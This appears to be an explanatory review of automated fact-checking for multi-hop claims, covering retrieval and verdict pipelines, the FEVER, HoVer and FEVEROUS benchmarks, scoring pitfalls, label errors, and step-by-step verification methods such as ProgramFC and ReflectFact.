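# Automated fact-checking of multi-hop claims against online misinformation, and where it fails

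## What automated fact-checking is meant to do, and how it checks a claim

Automated fact-checking uses software to assess whether a factual statement is true. A typical system takes a claim, such as a sentence from a political speech or a social media post, searches Wikipedia or the web for relevant documents, and returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. The central task, claim verification, is deciding whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to do either. Some claims can be checked against a single document, but a multi-hop claim requires combining facts from two or more.

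Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain choose public statements, investigate them and publish what they find. Computer scientists began trying to automate this work in the 2010s, mainly because it is slow to do by hand. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, illustrate this with Donald Trump's claim in a 2020 presidential debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back none. To check it, a journalist has to find the job figures for both administrations, weigh the reliability of each source and choose fair start and end dates for the comparison. This can take a professional several hours or days, while a reader can repost the claim in seconds. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, point out that language models have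 widened this gap by letting anyone produce false articles and posts in bulk.

The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active human fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. More than 30 projects stopped posting in 2025 and only 10 started, according to Ryan's *2026 census* (2026). The International Fact-Checking Network's *2026 State of Fact Checkers* (2026), based on survey responses from 141 organisations in 71 countries, found that coverage also fell in every topic category.

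### From a verdict to less harm

A verdict has no effect until somebody sees it and acts on it, and research papers have often been unclear about who that would be. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examined the introductions of 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and neighbouring tasks to identify the intended users and uses. Limiting misinformation was the aim of 82 of the papers, but 56 gave at least one account of the intended use that was too vague to assess. Commonly, these accounts said that the system would identify false claims but not what would happen to a claim after that. The clearer proposals, and the way people now use chatbots, suggest four ways a verdict could reduce harm.

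One purpose is to warn readers by having a platform or browser add-on attach a label or note to a false post. This assumes that the warning arrives before most people have seen the post, that it appears on enough copies of the claim, and that readers who see it believe it. Low coverage alone can make this approach fail. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, reported that crowdsourced notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Experiments with readers are needed to find out whether those who see a warning change their minds.

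A verdict can also go to a platform's moderators, who may delete the post, show it to fewer people or pass it to a human reviewer. This assumes that the platform has a rule against false content and is willing to enforce it, that mistakes are rare enough to tolerate, and that acting on the post reduces belief in the claim. The second assumption is hard to meet at scale. If a system wrongly refutes 5% of true posts, it will flag 50,000 of every million true posts it checks. Schlichtkrull and colleagues doubt the third assumption, at least for automatic deletion, because removing a message can push it onto other platforms or draw attention to it.

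Fact-checkers themselves want help with their work, which 18 of the 100 papers proposed. To be useful, a tool must take over a time-consuming part of the job, and a professional must be able to check its output faster than she could do the work from scratch. A bare true-or-false score meets neither condition well, and fact-checkers have expressed strong scepticism about such scores. More papers (22) aimed to automate the whole process without a human in the loop, but their methods often did not fit this aim. Among papers that sought to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classifying claims and only 31% included any search for evidence, although finding and explaining evidence makes up most of a published fact-check.

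Finally, a system can answer a user directly, when someone puts a claim to a chatbot or a dedicated site. This assumes that the user has doubts and states the claim fairly, that the system can reach current evidence, and that the user can tell a well-founded answer from one that is only fluent. No editor checks the answer for mistakes before the user sees it. Only 8 of the 100 papers planned to help readers directly, through warnings or answers, but most of them predate chatbots that search the web, so the figure is a poor guide to present use.

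Even among the clearly stated uses, only 18% came with a citation to work suggesting they would be effective.

### The steps of a check

Most systems follow the same order of steps as a human fact-checker. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version for an annual research competition, in which a system decides whether a claim is worth checking, looks for an earlier fact-check, gathers evidence, reaches a verdict and writes up the result. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake tends to carry through to the end.

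The first step is to pick out claims that can be checked and are worth checking. "Cubist art is beautiful" is an opinion, and "I woke up at 7 am today" is a factual statement for which nobody could collect evidence. "Water is wet" is easy to check but not worth the effort. Which claims are worth checking depends on who is choosing and when, so software trained on journalists' past choices may overlook the same kinds of claims they did, as Guo and colleagues warn.

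False claims also come back in new wording, so a system can compare a new claim with a database of published fact-checks before doing new research. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, extend this idea from reusing verdicts to reusing individual pieces of evidence from old fact-checks, which may be relevant to a new claim even when the old verdict is not.

If no earlier check fits, the system turns to retrieval, the search step that returns candidate passages. One of the two dominant methods is keyword search, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Its standard formula, BM25, raises a document's score for each shared word. Words that are rare in the collection add more than common ones, and repeated uses of a word add progressively less. The formula also corrects for length so that long documents do not rank higher simply because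 they contain more words. BM25 handles unusual names well but synonyms poorly. For example, the word "physician" in a query does not raise the score of a passage that has only "doctor".

Search by learned similarity matches texts by meaning instead. A neural network converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that acts as coordinates, and is trained to place texts with related content close together. The system converts the claim the same way and returns the nearest passages. This handles synonyms well but can miss differences that matter in fact-checking, such as a different year or surname.

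Either method may return dozens of passages, and the system then has to choose among them. Systems commonly use a reranker, a slower model that reads the claim and one passage together and scores how well they fit. *Verify-in-the-Graph* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025) applies BM25, then learned similarity, then a reranker, and keeps at most 15 documents. Later steps cannot use the documents discarded here. Because rerankers and search engines select for relevance to the query, they can miss a passage that is necessary for a verdict but doesn't look relevant to the claim as worded.

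The remaining passages go to the judge, a model that reads them with the claim and returns a verdict. Older systems used a small classifier trained on pairs of claims and evidence, while newer ones usually use a large language model with written instructions. Many systems also split the claim into simpler sub-claims or questions and check each separately, which is called decomposition.

The last step is the justification. It may be only the list of passages that the judge received, or it may be a written explanation, and the 2026 competition requires full articles with citations. *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024) distinguishes systems that produce the justification before the verdict, together with it, after it, or through an independent process. The timing matters because an explanation written after the verdict is made to fit it, so it can be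 plausible and still misdescribe how the system reached that verdict. Guo and colleagues therefore treat plausibility and faithfulness as separate qualities.

### Verdict labels and scores

The usual labels are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", which means that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because most systems never assess the evidence itself. If the source is wrong, a system that works as intended will label a false claim "supported".

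The line between "refuted" and "not enough information" is hard to draw. For example, evidence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer does not strictly refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, a large collection of test claims, told their annotators to answer "not enough information" in such cases. Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, a collection of multi-hop claims, found that trained annotators could not separate the two labels consistently and merged them into one, "not supported". A "not supported" verdict on such a test therefore does not mean that the claim is false, and a platform that labelled every such claim "false" would mislabel some true ones.

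The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims that get the right verdict. It misleads when one label is much more common than the others, which is normal because fact-checkers tend to investigate statements they already doubt. If 90 of 100 claims are false and 10 are true, a system that ignores the evidence and labels every claim false is right 90 times. A system that uses the evidence and correctly labels 8 of the true claims and 78 of the false ones is right only 86 times.

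| | Refutes everything | Reads the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| True claims supported (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| False claims refuted (of 90) | 90 | 78 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| F1 for "supported" | 0 | 0.53 |
| F1 for "refuted" | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The useless judge has the higher accuracy, but the second judge has the higher macro-F1, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 combines precision, the share of verdicts with that label that are correct, and recall, the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. With P for precision and R for recall, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high. The second judge called 20 claims supported and was right about 8, so its precision for that label is 0.4. It found 8 of the 10 true claims, so its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.53. Authors often multiply macro-F1 by 100, so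 that 0.73 becomes 73.

Because macro-F1 gives the ten true claims as much weight as the ninety false ones, one more mistake on a true claim would lower the second judge's macro-F1 by almost 0.03 but its accuracy by only 0.01. Small differences on small tests are therefore not very reliable. Neither macro-F1 nor accuracy measures whether the judge had the right evidence or guessed, so some benchmarks add a stricter score that credits a correct verdict only when the system also returns the reference evidence, the passages that annotators marked as sufficient to settle the claim.

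### Why Wikipedia became the usual source

Training and testing a system requires thousands of claims with reference evidence attached, and fact-checking sites could not easily supply them. One early collection, from 2014, had only 106 claims. A later one had 12,800 from PolitiFact, but the evidence was embedded in the journalists' prose, where a program could not readily use it. Researchers got around this by using Wikipedia, which covers many subjects in short factual sentences and which anyone may copy. They can freeze a copy from a given date so that every system searches the same text, and annotators can mark the exact sentences that settle a claim. Links between articles show which pages are related, which makes it practical to write claims that span several of them.

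Using Wikipedia as the only source is convenient, but it assumes that a claim is supported if it matches what is in Wikipedia. Journalists follow the opposite rule, which Schlichtkrull and colleagues quote from a verification handbook: "never parrot or trust sources". Many of the claims fact-checkers handle, such as a rumour from this morning, have no settled encyclopedia entry. Fact-checkers also use other kinds of sources. Full Fact, for instance, draws on government tables and legal documents.

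### A multi-hop claim worked by hand

Pham and colleagues illustrate what joining facts involves with the claim that Middlebury College and the school that awarded Eddie George his MBA are both private. The claim describes the business school that George, a former American football player, attended but doesn't name it. This makes the school a hidden entity, meaning one that a checker must identify before checking anything about it.

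So the checker first has to find where George took his degree. According to Wikipedia's article on him, it was Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. The checker needs that answer before it can look up Northwestern, whose article describes it as a private research university in Evanston, Illinois. The claim names Middlebury, so the checker can look it up directly, and its article describes a private liberal arts college in Vermont. Both institutions are private, so the claim is supported. This is a three-hop claim, because it needs three documents and Jiang and colleagues count one hop for each.

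Suppose a system searches once, using the whole claim as its query. BM25 will easily find the articles on George and Middlebury, since "Eddie", "MBA" and "Middlebury" are rare words. The opening of the Northwestern article shares little with the claim except "private", which also appears in the articles on many other universities. Learned similarity may favour pages about private universities, but nothing in the claim points to Northwestern over Stanford or Duke. The missing search term is in the George article, so the system has to read that article before it can search for the Northwestern one. A language model might have learned in training where George studied and skip the first search, but then no retrieved document supports that step.

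Even with the right article, a system can reach the wrong verdict. George played college football at Ohio State, a public university, and has since coached at two others. A system that mistakes the first university on his page for the one in the claim will refute a true statement. The system built by Pham and colleagues correctly identified the Kellogg School, but it wrongly rejected the sub-claim that Kellogg is a private school and so refuted the whole claim.

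Claim writers can lengthen the chain by replacing another name with a description. In a version that Jiang and colleagues print, Middlebury is also identified only by description, as the one missing member of a group of colleges known as the Little Ivies, so a checker needs a fourth article to identify it. This version also places both schools in Pennsylvania. According to the retrieved passages, they are in Illinois and Vermont, but the passages contain no statement that a town in Illinois is not in Pennsylvania. Any reader would know this from general knowledge and call the claim refuted. A judge strictly limited to the passages would answer "not enough information", and Jiang and colleagues list the claim among their ambiguous cases.

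## Test claims written from Wikipedia: what the benchmarks measure

Paid annotators wrote the claims in the three best-known test collections, FEVER, HoVer and FEVEROUS, from Wikipedia articles. Scores are hard to compare because the collections differ in design and researchers run the same collection in different ways. Some researchers make the system search for evidence, while others supply the reference evidence and test only how well the system judges the claim.

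### FEVER: one altered fact at a time

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER's 185,445 claims from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, copied in June 2017. Each annotator received a random sentence and wrote claims that each stated a single fact, such as "Keanu Reeves has acted in a Shakespeare play". The annotator then reworded the claims, negated them, made them more general or more specific, or swapped a person, thing or relation for another. Some changes left a true claim true, while others made it false or impossible to check. In a separate step, annotators who knew which page a claim came from, but not which sentence, chose the verdict and marked the sentences that justified it.

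Only about 12% of FEVER claims need evidence from more than one page. One such claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. Checking it takes the article on the riots, which gives the location as Los Angeles County, and the article on the county, which gives its population rank. For most other claims, a system has to find and read only one article, so a good FEVER score is weak evidence that it can combine facts from different articles.

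The first system, from 2018, picked the five pages and then the five sentences whose wording best matched the claim, and passed those sentences to a small neural classifier. It chose the right label for 50.91% of the test claims, compared with about 33% for random guessing. FEVER's main score also requires a complete set of reference sentences for supported and refuted claims, and the system scored 31.87% on it.

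This stricter score is somewhat too harsh, because annotators missed some of the evidence. Regular annotators found only 72% of the evidence sentences that experts found when searching all of Wikipedia without a time limit. Thorne and colleagues also read 961 answers that had been counted as wrong. In 22% of them, the system had found evidence that no annotator had marked, but in 58%, its search had found no correct evidence.

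### HoVer: longer chains, fewer names

Jiang and colleagues started from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each take two Wikipedia articles to answer. Crowd workers merged a question and its answer into a statement. One statement was that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for 2006, in the top series of the American racing organisation NASCAR. The two articles needed here cover the driver and the car. The researchers kept a claim if at least two of three other workers accepted it.

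To add a third hop, a worker replaced Carpentier's name with a description from a third article, which identified him as the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 season of another racing series. For the fourth hop, the claim described the Ford Fusion only as the model of car that Trevor Bayne drives. Each replacement adds a fact to join and removes a name, so a low score on four-hop claims could come from either change, and researchers cannot separate the two effects using HoVer alone.

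Jiang and colleagues then added claims that the evidence might not support. Workers negated existing claims or made them more specific or more general, while software replaced ordinary words and names. Five workers labelled each claim using only the supplied passages, and Jiang and colleagues kept it if at least three agreed. The collection has 26,171 claims. Half of the 4,000 claims in the development set, which most later papers use for testing, are supported.

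The first system searched by word overlap and used versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, to choose passages and judge the claim. The table shows how the system and people performed at each number of hops.

| | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| All needed articles in the top 5 search results | 42% | 10% | 0.4% |
| All needed articles in the top 100 search results | 80% | 39% | 16% |
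| Correct verdicts by BERT with reference evidence | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| Correct verdicts by BERT from the claim alone | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% |
| Correct verdicts by people with reference evidence | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% |

Search gets sharply worse as claims require more hops. When given the evidence, BERT was almost as accurate on four-hop claims as on two-hop claims. People scored about five points lower on four-hop claims than on two-hop claims, but they checked only 100 claims in all, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

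When the system had to find its own evidence, it still gave the right verdict on 73.7% of claims, but it gave the right verdict and found at least one reference sentence from every article needed on only 14.5%. About four in five of its correct verdicts were therefore based on incomplete evidence. Because there are only two labels, a system can often be right by answering "not supported" when it finds too little evidence, or by using clues in the claim's wording. People who did the whole task on a sample of 100 claims gave the right verdict on 88% and the right verdict with evidence on 81%, so they rarely got an answer right without the evidence for it.

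### FEVEROUS: tables, numbers and a label for each difficulty

FEVER and HoVer contain no evidence from tables, where many of Wikipedia's numbers appear. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) includes tables and has 87,026 claims based on whole articles from December 2020. An annotator received either a table or four consecutive sentences and wrote three claims. The first used only that material, the second also needed information from elsewhere on Wikipedia, and the third was an altered version of one of the others. A different annotator then searched Wikipedia for evidence and chose the verdict. The claims average about 25 words, compared with 9 in FEVER.

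The annotators who checked the claims also recorded the main difficulty of each one:

| Main difficulty | Share of claims | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop reasoning | 16% | Joining evidence from two or more articles or sections |
| Tables and text together | 14% | Reading a table with the help of sentences outside it |
| Numerical reasoning | 10% | Counting, comparing or calculating |
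| Ambiguous names | 2% | Choosing among people or things that share a name |
| Search terms missing from the claim | 1% | Working out what to search for |
| Other | 56% | None of these |

For example, one claim has an Adam Smith playing football for Bristol Rovers, and Wikipedia lists four footballers called Adam Smith. Another gives the population of an Indian village and adds that nearly half the residents do not work, a share that a checker has to calculate from two figures.

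In these percentages, "multi-hop" includes claims that need two sections of the same article, which HoVer would not count as multi-hop. Each claim is assigned only one main difficulty, so a claim that requires two articles and a subtraction appears in just one row. Annotators wrote the claims starting from random pieces of Wikipedia, under guidelines that told them to avoid contemporary politics and disputed topics, so the percentages do not show how often each difficulty occurs in online misinformation.

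The claim writers also predicted the main difficulty in checking each claim, and they were often wrong. They expected 21,130 multi-hop claims, but the checkers chose that label for only 14,100. They expected ambiguous names to be the main difficulty in 1,046 claims, but the checkers found 1,754. Aly and colleagues suggest that the writers overlooked ambiguous names because they already had the right page open and didn't have to search for it. Anyone who writes test claims from a known source could easily make the same mistake.

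The first FEVEROUS system returned both the right verdict and complete evidence for 18% of test claims. It found complete evidence for 29%, so search was again the main limit. When given the reference evidence, its judge had an F1 of 0.89 for "supported" and 0.87 for "refuted", but only 0.34 for "not enough information".

Scores by type of difficulty are less common. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) reports them for a system in which several copies of a language model share the work, tested on a sample of FEVEROUS. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the system reached a macro-F1 of 0.681 on claims that combine text and tables. Aly and colleagues, who created FEVEROUS, also had trouble with numerical claims. They found that miscounting long columns of cells was one reason two annotators gave opposite verdicts, and their first system had no component for arithmetic.

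FEVEROUS also uses a different labelling rule from FEVER. Its annotators asked whether the claim would have misled them, given the evidence they found. Under this rule, the claim that Shakira is Canadian counts as refuted, while FEVER's guidelines treat it as neither supported nor refuted. A judge that gives the same verdict on the same claim in both tests can therefore be marked wrong in one of them.

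### Scores from newer models

The systems released with these benchmarks are far behind current technology. Later systems score higher, but each score depends on the model and on whether it had to find the evidence itself.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 281 HoVer claims with the documents supplied, after removing ambiguous cases and correcting wrong labels. The best result came from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, which reached a macro-F1 of 85.3 out of 100 with nine worked examples in its instructions. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, scored 81.6, and MiniCheck, a much smaller model trained specifically to check claims, scored 74.9. BERT's accuracy of 81.2% in 2020 was not far below o1's score, but BERT had trained on more than 18,000 HoVer claims and could learn the habits of the people who wrote them. The nine examples shown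 to o1 came from other collections.

Supplied evidence is still a common setting in 2026. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test GPT-4o-mini on all 4,000 development claims. Its method makes the model re-examine each step of its reasoning, and it beat the strongest of ten alternatives by 3.32% in macro-F1. Because the evidence was supplied, this result reflects how well the system reads and combines facts, and doesn't show that it could have found them on Wikipedia.

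Scores are much lower when the system has to search. The GPT-4o-mini system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* retrieved its own evidence and had a macro-F1 of 0.617 on three-hop HoVer claims and 0.507 on four-hop claims, the longest in the test. Random guessing gets about 0.5 on an evenly split test with two labels, so this system did hardly better than chance on the four-hop claims.

Even for FEVER's simpler claims, accuracy depends on the size of the collection searched. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, on 100 FEVER claims. The model was right on 81% when it searched a store of 46 passages, each of which was reference evidence for at least one claim. When the researchers replaced the small stores with full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points across their three test sets.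 This implies a FEVER score between 52% and 64% when the model searches all of Wikipedia.

None of these scores comes from the strongest models of 2026, so they do not show the limit of what AI can do. Research papers tend to lag behind the models. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) still includes results that earlier researchers obtained with GPT-3.5, although it keeps them separate from comparisons on the same model. Scores from benchmarks with similar names may also not be comparable. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (2026) tests a system that has to search for evidence, as a real fact-checker does, but one of its two tests is FEVEROUS-S, a simplified subset of FEVEROUS whose scores cannot be compared with those on the full set.

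### Clues in the wording

Annotators who alter thousands of claims fall into habits, and a model can learn those habits instead of checking the claims. Many FEVER annotators had trouble doing more than adding "not" when asked to negate a claim. A model can then learn to label claims containing "not" as false, whatever the evidence.

Researchers test whether the wording of claims gives away their labels by training a model on the claims alone. Aly and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Schuster and colleagues in which such a model labelled about 62% of FEVER claims correctly, compared with 33% for always giving the same answer. FEVER's first full system, which did search for evidence, scored only 50.91%. On HoVer, BERT reached 63.7% from the claims alone, where guessing gets 50%. Jiang and colleagues had tried to limit this problem in HoVer by keeping only some of the negated claims, mostly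 ones without an explicit negation word.

While annotators were writing the FEVEROUS claims, Aly and colleagues checked for words that went with a particular verdict. A model given only the claims, without the evidence, was right 58% of the time, barely above the 56% for always answering "supported". By this measure, FEVEROUS is the most trustworthy of the three benchmarks. Wording clues are mainly a danger with models trained on a benchmark's own claims, since a general-purpose model that has never seen those claims could not have learned the clues.

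### Shortcuts in the evidence

The "not enough information" label creates another shortcut. FEVER has no reference evidence for these claims, so training a judge on them requires adding passages that do not settle them. Thorne and colleagues tried using either a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. The judge trained on random sentences scored higher when reference evidence was supplied for the other claims, at 88% against 81%. It scored lower in the full system with correct evidence required, at 24% against 33%. It had learned to recognise passages on the wrong subject, but real searches mostly return passages on the right subject that may still leave the claim open.

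Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured the effect more directly, mainly on scientific claims. They trained copies of the same judge on different kinds of insufficient evidence and tested them on 54 cases where people had confirmed that a related passage did not settle the claim. A judge trained with a fixed placeholder instead of evidence recognised none of the 54 as insufficient, though it scored perfectly on tests that used the same placeholder. Training on unrelated passages raised the share recognised to 22%, and training on closely related but insufficient passages raised it to 69%.

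The judge trained on unrelated passages labelled 57% of the 54 cases "supported" because it treated a passage on the same topic as proof, a kind of mistake that matters for misinformation. FEVEROUS reduces this problem by requiring annotators to mark the most relevant passages even when those passages cannot settle a claim. However, only 5% of its claims are labelled as ones the evidence cannot settle, so a model has few examples to learn from.

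### Memory, old pages and contradictions

Wikipedia is a common source of training text for language models, and FEVER has been public since 2018. A model's training data may therefore include the answer to a test claim, or even the claim and its label. The model can then give the right verdict even when its search for evidence fails, and the score will overstate how well the system would handle a new rumour.

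Zhao and colleagues try to catch reliance on memory at each step by asking the model the same question with and without the evidence. If the two answers match, the model has to answer again and quote the passage that supports its answer. A match does not prove that the model relied on memory, since the passage and the memory may both be correct. The procedure is a safeguard and does not measure how many points memory adds to a HoVer score. Memory can also lower scores, when a model follows its memory instead of a passage that contradicts it.

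The search step can have the same problem, because models that search by learned similarity often train on fact-checking benchmarks. Pavlíček and colleagues therefore chose a search model whose training data excluded FEVER. But their 100 FEVER claims came from the benchmark's public training set, which the judge may have been trained on.

Facts also change after researchers freeze a copy of Wikipedia. The original wording of the HoVer claim about Carpentier describes him as "currently" driving a Ford Fusion, so the verdict depends on the date of the article. A system that searches the live web, or a model that learned from later pages, can give an up-to-date answer that the test marks wrong. Giving every system the same old copy solves this for search, but it does not remove newer facts that a model learned in training.

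Wikipedia pages sometimes contradict each other. Thorne and colleagues found that one page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd, so a claim about the ranking is supported or refuted depending on which page the system finds. Among the 961 wrong answers they examined, the system had found evidence that contradicted the reference evidence in only five, and some of those were cases of mistaken identity. The problem therefore looks small in FEVER, but FEVER uses only the opening sections of articles. FEVEROUS covers whole articles and tables, so contradictions are more likely. When building FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues removed pages and sections that Wikipedia's editors had flagged for missing references, but they told claim writers not to worry about whether the rest was correct.

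### Wrong and debatable labels

People do not always agree on the right verdict, which limits what a very high score can mean. When Jiang and colleagues had another annotator relabel 100 HoVer claims using three labels, only 63% of the labels matched. This rose to 90% after they merged "refuted" and "not enough information". A system that scored 97% on HoVer would agree with the labels more often than a careful person does, which might be partly because it had learned the annotators' habits. FEVER's simpler claims cause fewer disputes. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 of them and found four wrong labels.

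Seo and colleagues looked for such problems in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including HoVer. Four leading language models judged every example. When at least one disagreed with the official label, other model calls checked whether its reasoning was complete and sound. This left 344 examples for the researchers to read. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 cases too ambiguous to have a single right answer, together about 16% of the total. They then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous cases and scored a separate group of models again.

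| Model | Macro-F1 before | Rank before | Macro-F1 after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

The much smaller MiniCheck seemed to beat o1 before the corrections, but trailed it by four points afterwards. Someone choosing a model based on the original scores would have wrongly concluded that a small specialised model was good enough.

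The method probably accounts for part of this reversal. Seo and colleagues read only examples where the answer from at least one of four leading language models differed from the label, so the corrections and removals tend to favour models that reason similarly. They left those four models out of the ranking to reduce the bias, but o1 may well give many of the same answers. They would also have missed label errors that all four models reproduced.

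The 16% is not an estimate for the benchmarks as a whole, as Seo and colleagues warn. They had already filtered out about 45% of the original examples as unverifiable, unclear or too easy, and balanced the labels in what remained. The share of ambiguous claims also varied between benchmarks. It was about 6% for HoVer (19 of the 300 claims sampled), compared with 9% across the whole set.

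## Breaking a claim into steps: controlled comparisons of methods

A system can check a multi-hop claim by searching once, then asking a language model to judge the whole claim from the results. Much of the research since 2023 instead breaks the check into steps, as a human fact-checker would. A fair test of whether this helps would give both approaches the same model, evidence and claims. Few published comparisons hold all three constant, so when a step-by-step method scores higher, the steps are often not the only possible explanation.

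### Searching one step at a time

Iterative retrieval handles hidden entities by using the results of each search to write the next query. In the Eddie George example, the first search supplies the name Northwestern for the second.

The simplest way to write the second query is to append the retrieved passage to the claim. The query grows with each search and picks up irrelevant details, such as George's football statistics. Zheng, Li and colleagues measured this drift in *MRR-FV* (2025) by scoring each query's similarity in meaning to the original claim, where 1 is a perfect match. The score fell from 0.85 at the first hop to 0.71 at the third. When their system, MRR-FV, used a language model to condense the claim and the evidence so far into a short query, the score fell only to 0.79. Similarity to the claim is an imperfect measure of a query's quality, because a second query that adds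 "Northwestern" is less similar to the claim but more useful.

In a follow-up, *Reasoning Paths as Signals*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to track how the pieces of evidence connect. Their system builds a graph of the words in the claim and the evidence found so far, linking neighbouring words within a sentence and related words in different sentences. A neural network passes information along these links and turns the graph into the next query. After the last search, the system builds one graph from the claim and the first piece of evidence, another that adds the second piece, and so on. A classifier reaches a verdict using all of these graphs, which record both the facts and the order in which they were found.

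This reasoning-path model judged 78.4% of four-hop HoVer claims correctly, compared with 76.0% for the best competing system. When the researchers replaced the model's repeated searches with a single search, it still judged 77.4% correctly, and the loss was even smaller on two- and three-hop claims. This is surprising, since a single search should often miss a hidden entity. One likely reason is that a system can often reach the right HoVer verdict without complete evidence, as BERT did.

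### Turning the claim into a plan

*Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProgramFC, in which a language model plans the whole check before any searching starts. The plan is a short program with three kinds of instruction. "Question" finds a missing fact, "Verify" checks a simple statement, and "Predict" combines the results using "and", "or" and "not", which needs no model. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, writes the program given 20 examples. FLAN-T5, a smaller Google model, answers the questions and checks the statements. In tests with search, it is given the ten paragraphs that BM25 ranks highest for each step.

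Pan and colleagues use the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* both come from Canada by birth. The program for it has four lines:

| Line of the program | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| fact_1 = Verify("James Cameron was born in Canada.") | Searches for this statement and finds that Cameron comes from Ontario | True |
| answer_1 = Question("Who is the director of the film Interstellar?") | Searches for the film and reads the director's name | Christopher Nolan |
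| fact_2 = Verify("{answer_1} was born in Canada.") | Inserts Nolan's name, searches again and finds that he comes from London | False |
| label = Predict(fact_1 and fact_2) | Checks whether both facts are true | False |

Nolan's name is not in the claim, so the system can only search for his birthplace after running the second line. On four-hop HoVer claims, this step-by-step search found 37.1% more of the reference paragraphs than a single search did.

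The verdicts improved less. When both had reference evidence, a single ProgramFC program beat FLAN-T5 alone by less than half a point of macro-F1 at two and three hops, and by 7.6 points at four hops. Part of the four-hop gain probably comes from Codex, a second model that ProgramFC uses and FLAN-T5 alone does not. Codex alone scored 63.5 at four hops, 2.2 points below the single program, and did slightly better than the program at three hops.

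Planning helped most when the model carrying out the steps was weak. An 80-million-parameter FLAN-T5 using programs written by Codex did about as well on four-hop claims as an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 without them.

Codex also wrote worse programs for claims with more hops. Pan and colleagues looked at 300 wrong verdicts, 100 each for two-, three- and four-hop claims. At two hops, the program was faulty in 29% of cases, and in the rest FLAN-T5 had failed to carry out a sound program. At four hops, the program was faulty in 77%. One claim described a ghost town, Emery, as near a city close to the Ohio Turnpike. Codex correctly wrote a question to identify that city, but added an unnecessary one asking which city is near Emery. The program then checked whether the two cities were near each other, instead of whether Emery was near the city in the claim.

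*Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang and Shu, 2023) introduced FOLK, which rewrites a claim as logical predicates, or statements in a fixed form, such as Won(Lubabalo Kondlo, a silver medal). In this example, the claim is that Kondlo, a draughts player, won silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, "inaugurated in July 2011 in Beijing". FOLK writes one predicate for the medal and another for the inauguration, turns each into a question and takes the answer from the top Google result. The search confirms the medal but dates the inauguration to December 2011, so the second predicate is false. FOLK supports a claim only if every predicate is true, so it correctly rejects this one. However, its written explanation gives the date as December 2012, which contradicts the search result.

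In a controlled test, Wang and Shu also gave the answers that FOLK had retrieved to the same model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. This method scored 44.6 on four-hop claims, compared with 60.4 for FOLK. Both methods used the same retrieved facts, so the difference came from how the model combined them. However, the test used only 100 claims from each benchmark.

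### Rechecking each step

In ProgramFC and FOLK, a mistake in one step passes to the next. ReflectFact (Zhao et al., 2026) tries to catch mistakes before that happens. It looks for an entity that the claim refers to but doesn't name, writes a question to identify it, answers the question from the evidence and puts the name into the claim. It then splits the rewritten claim into questions, answers each one and uses the answers to reach a verdict.

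After a step such as replacing a description with a name, the model receives its own input and output again, with instructions that this is part of a fact-check and that it must report any error. If it finds one, it redoes the step. One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows why this check matters. A claim refers to "a 2017 American black comedy crime film", and the model replaces this with the title *War Dogs*. That film came out in 2016, so the replacement removes the error the system was supposed to find.

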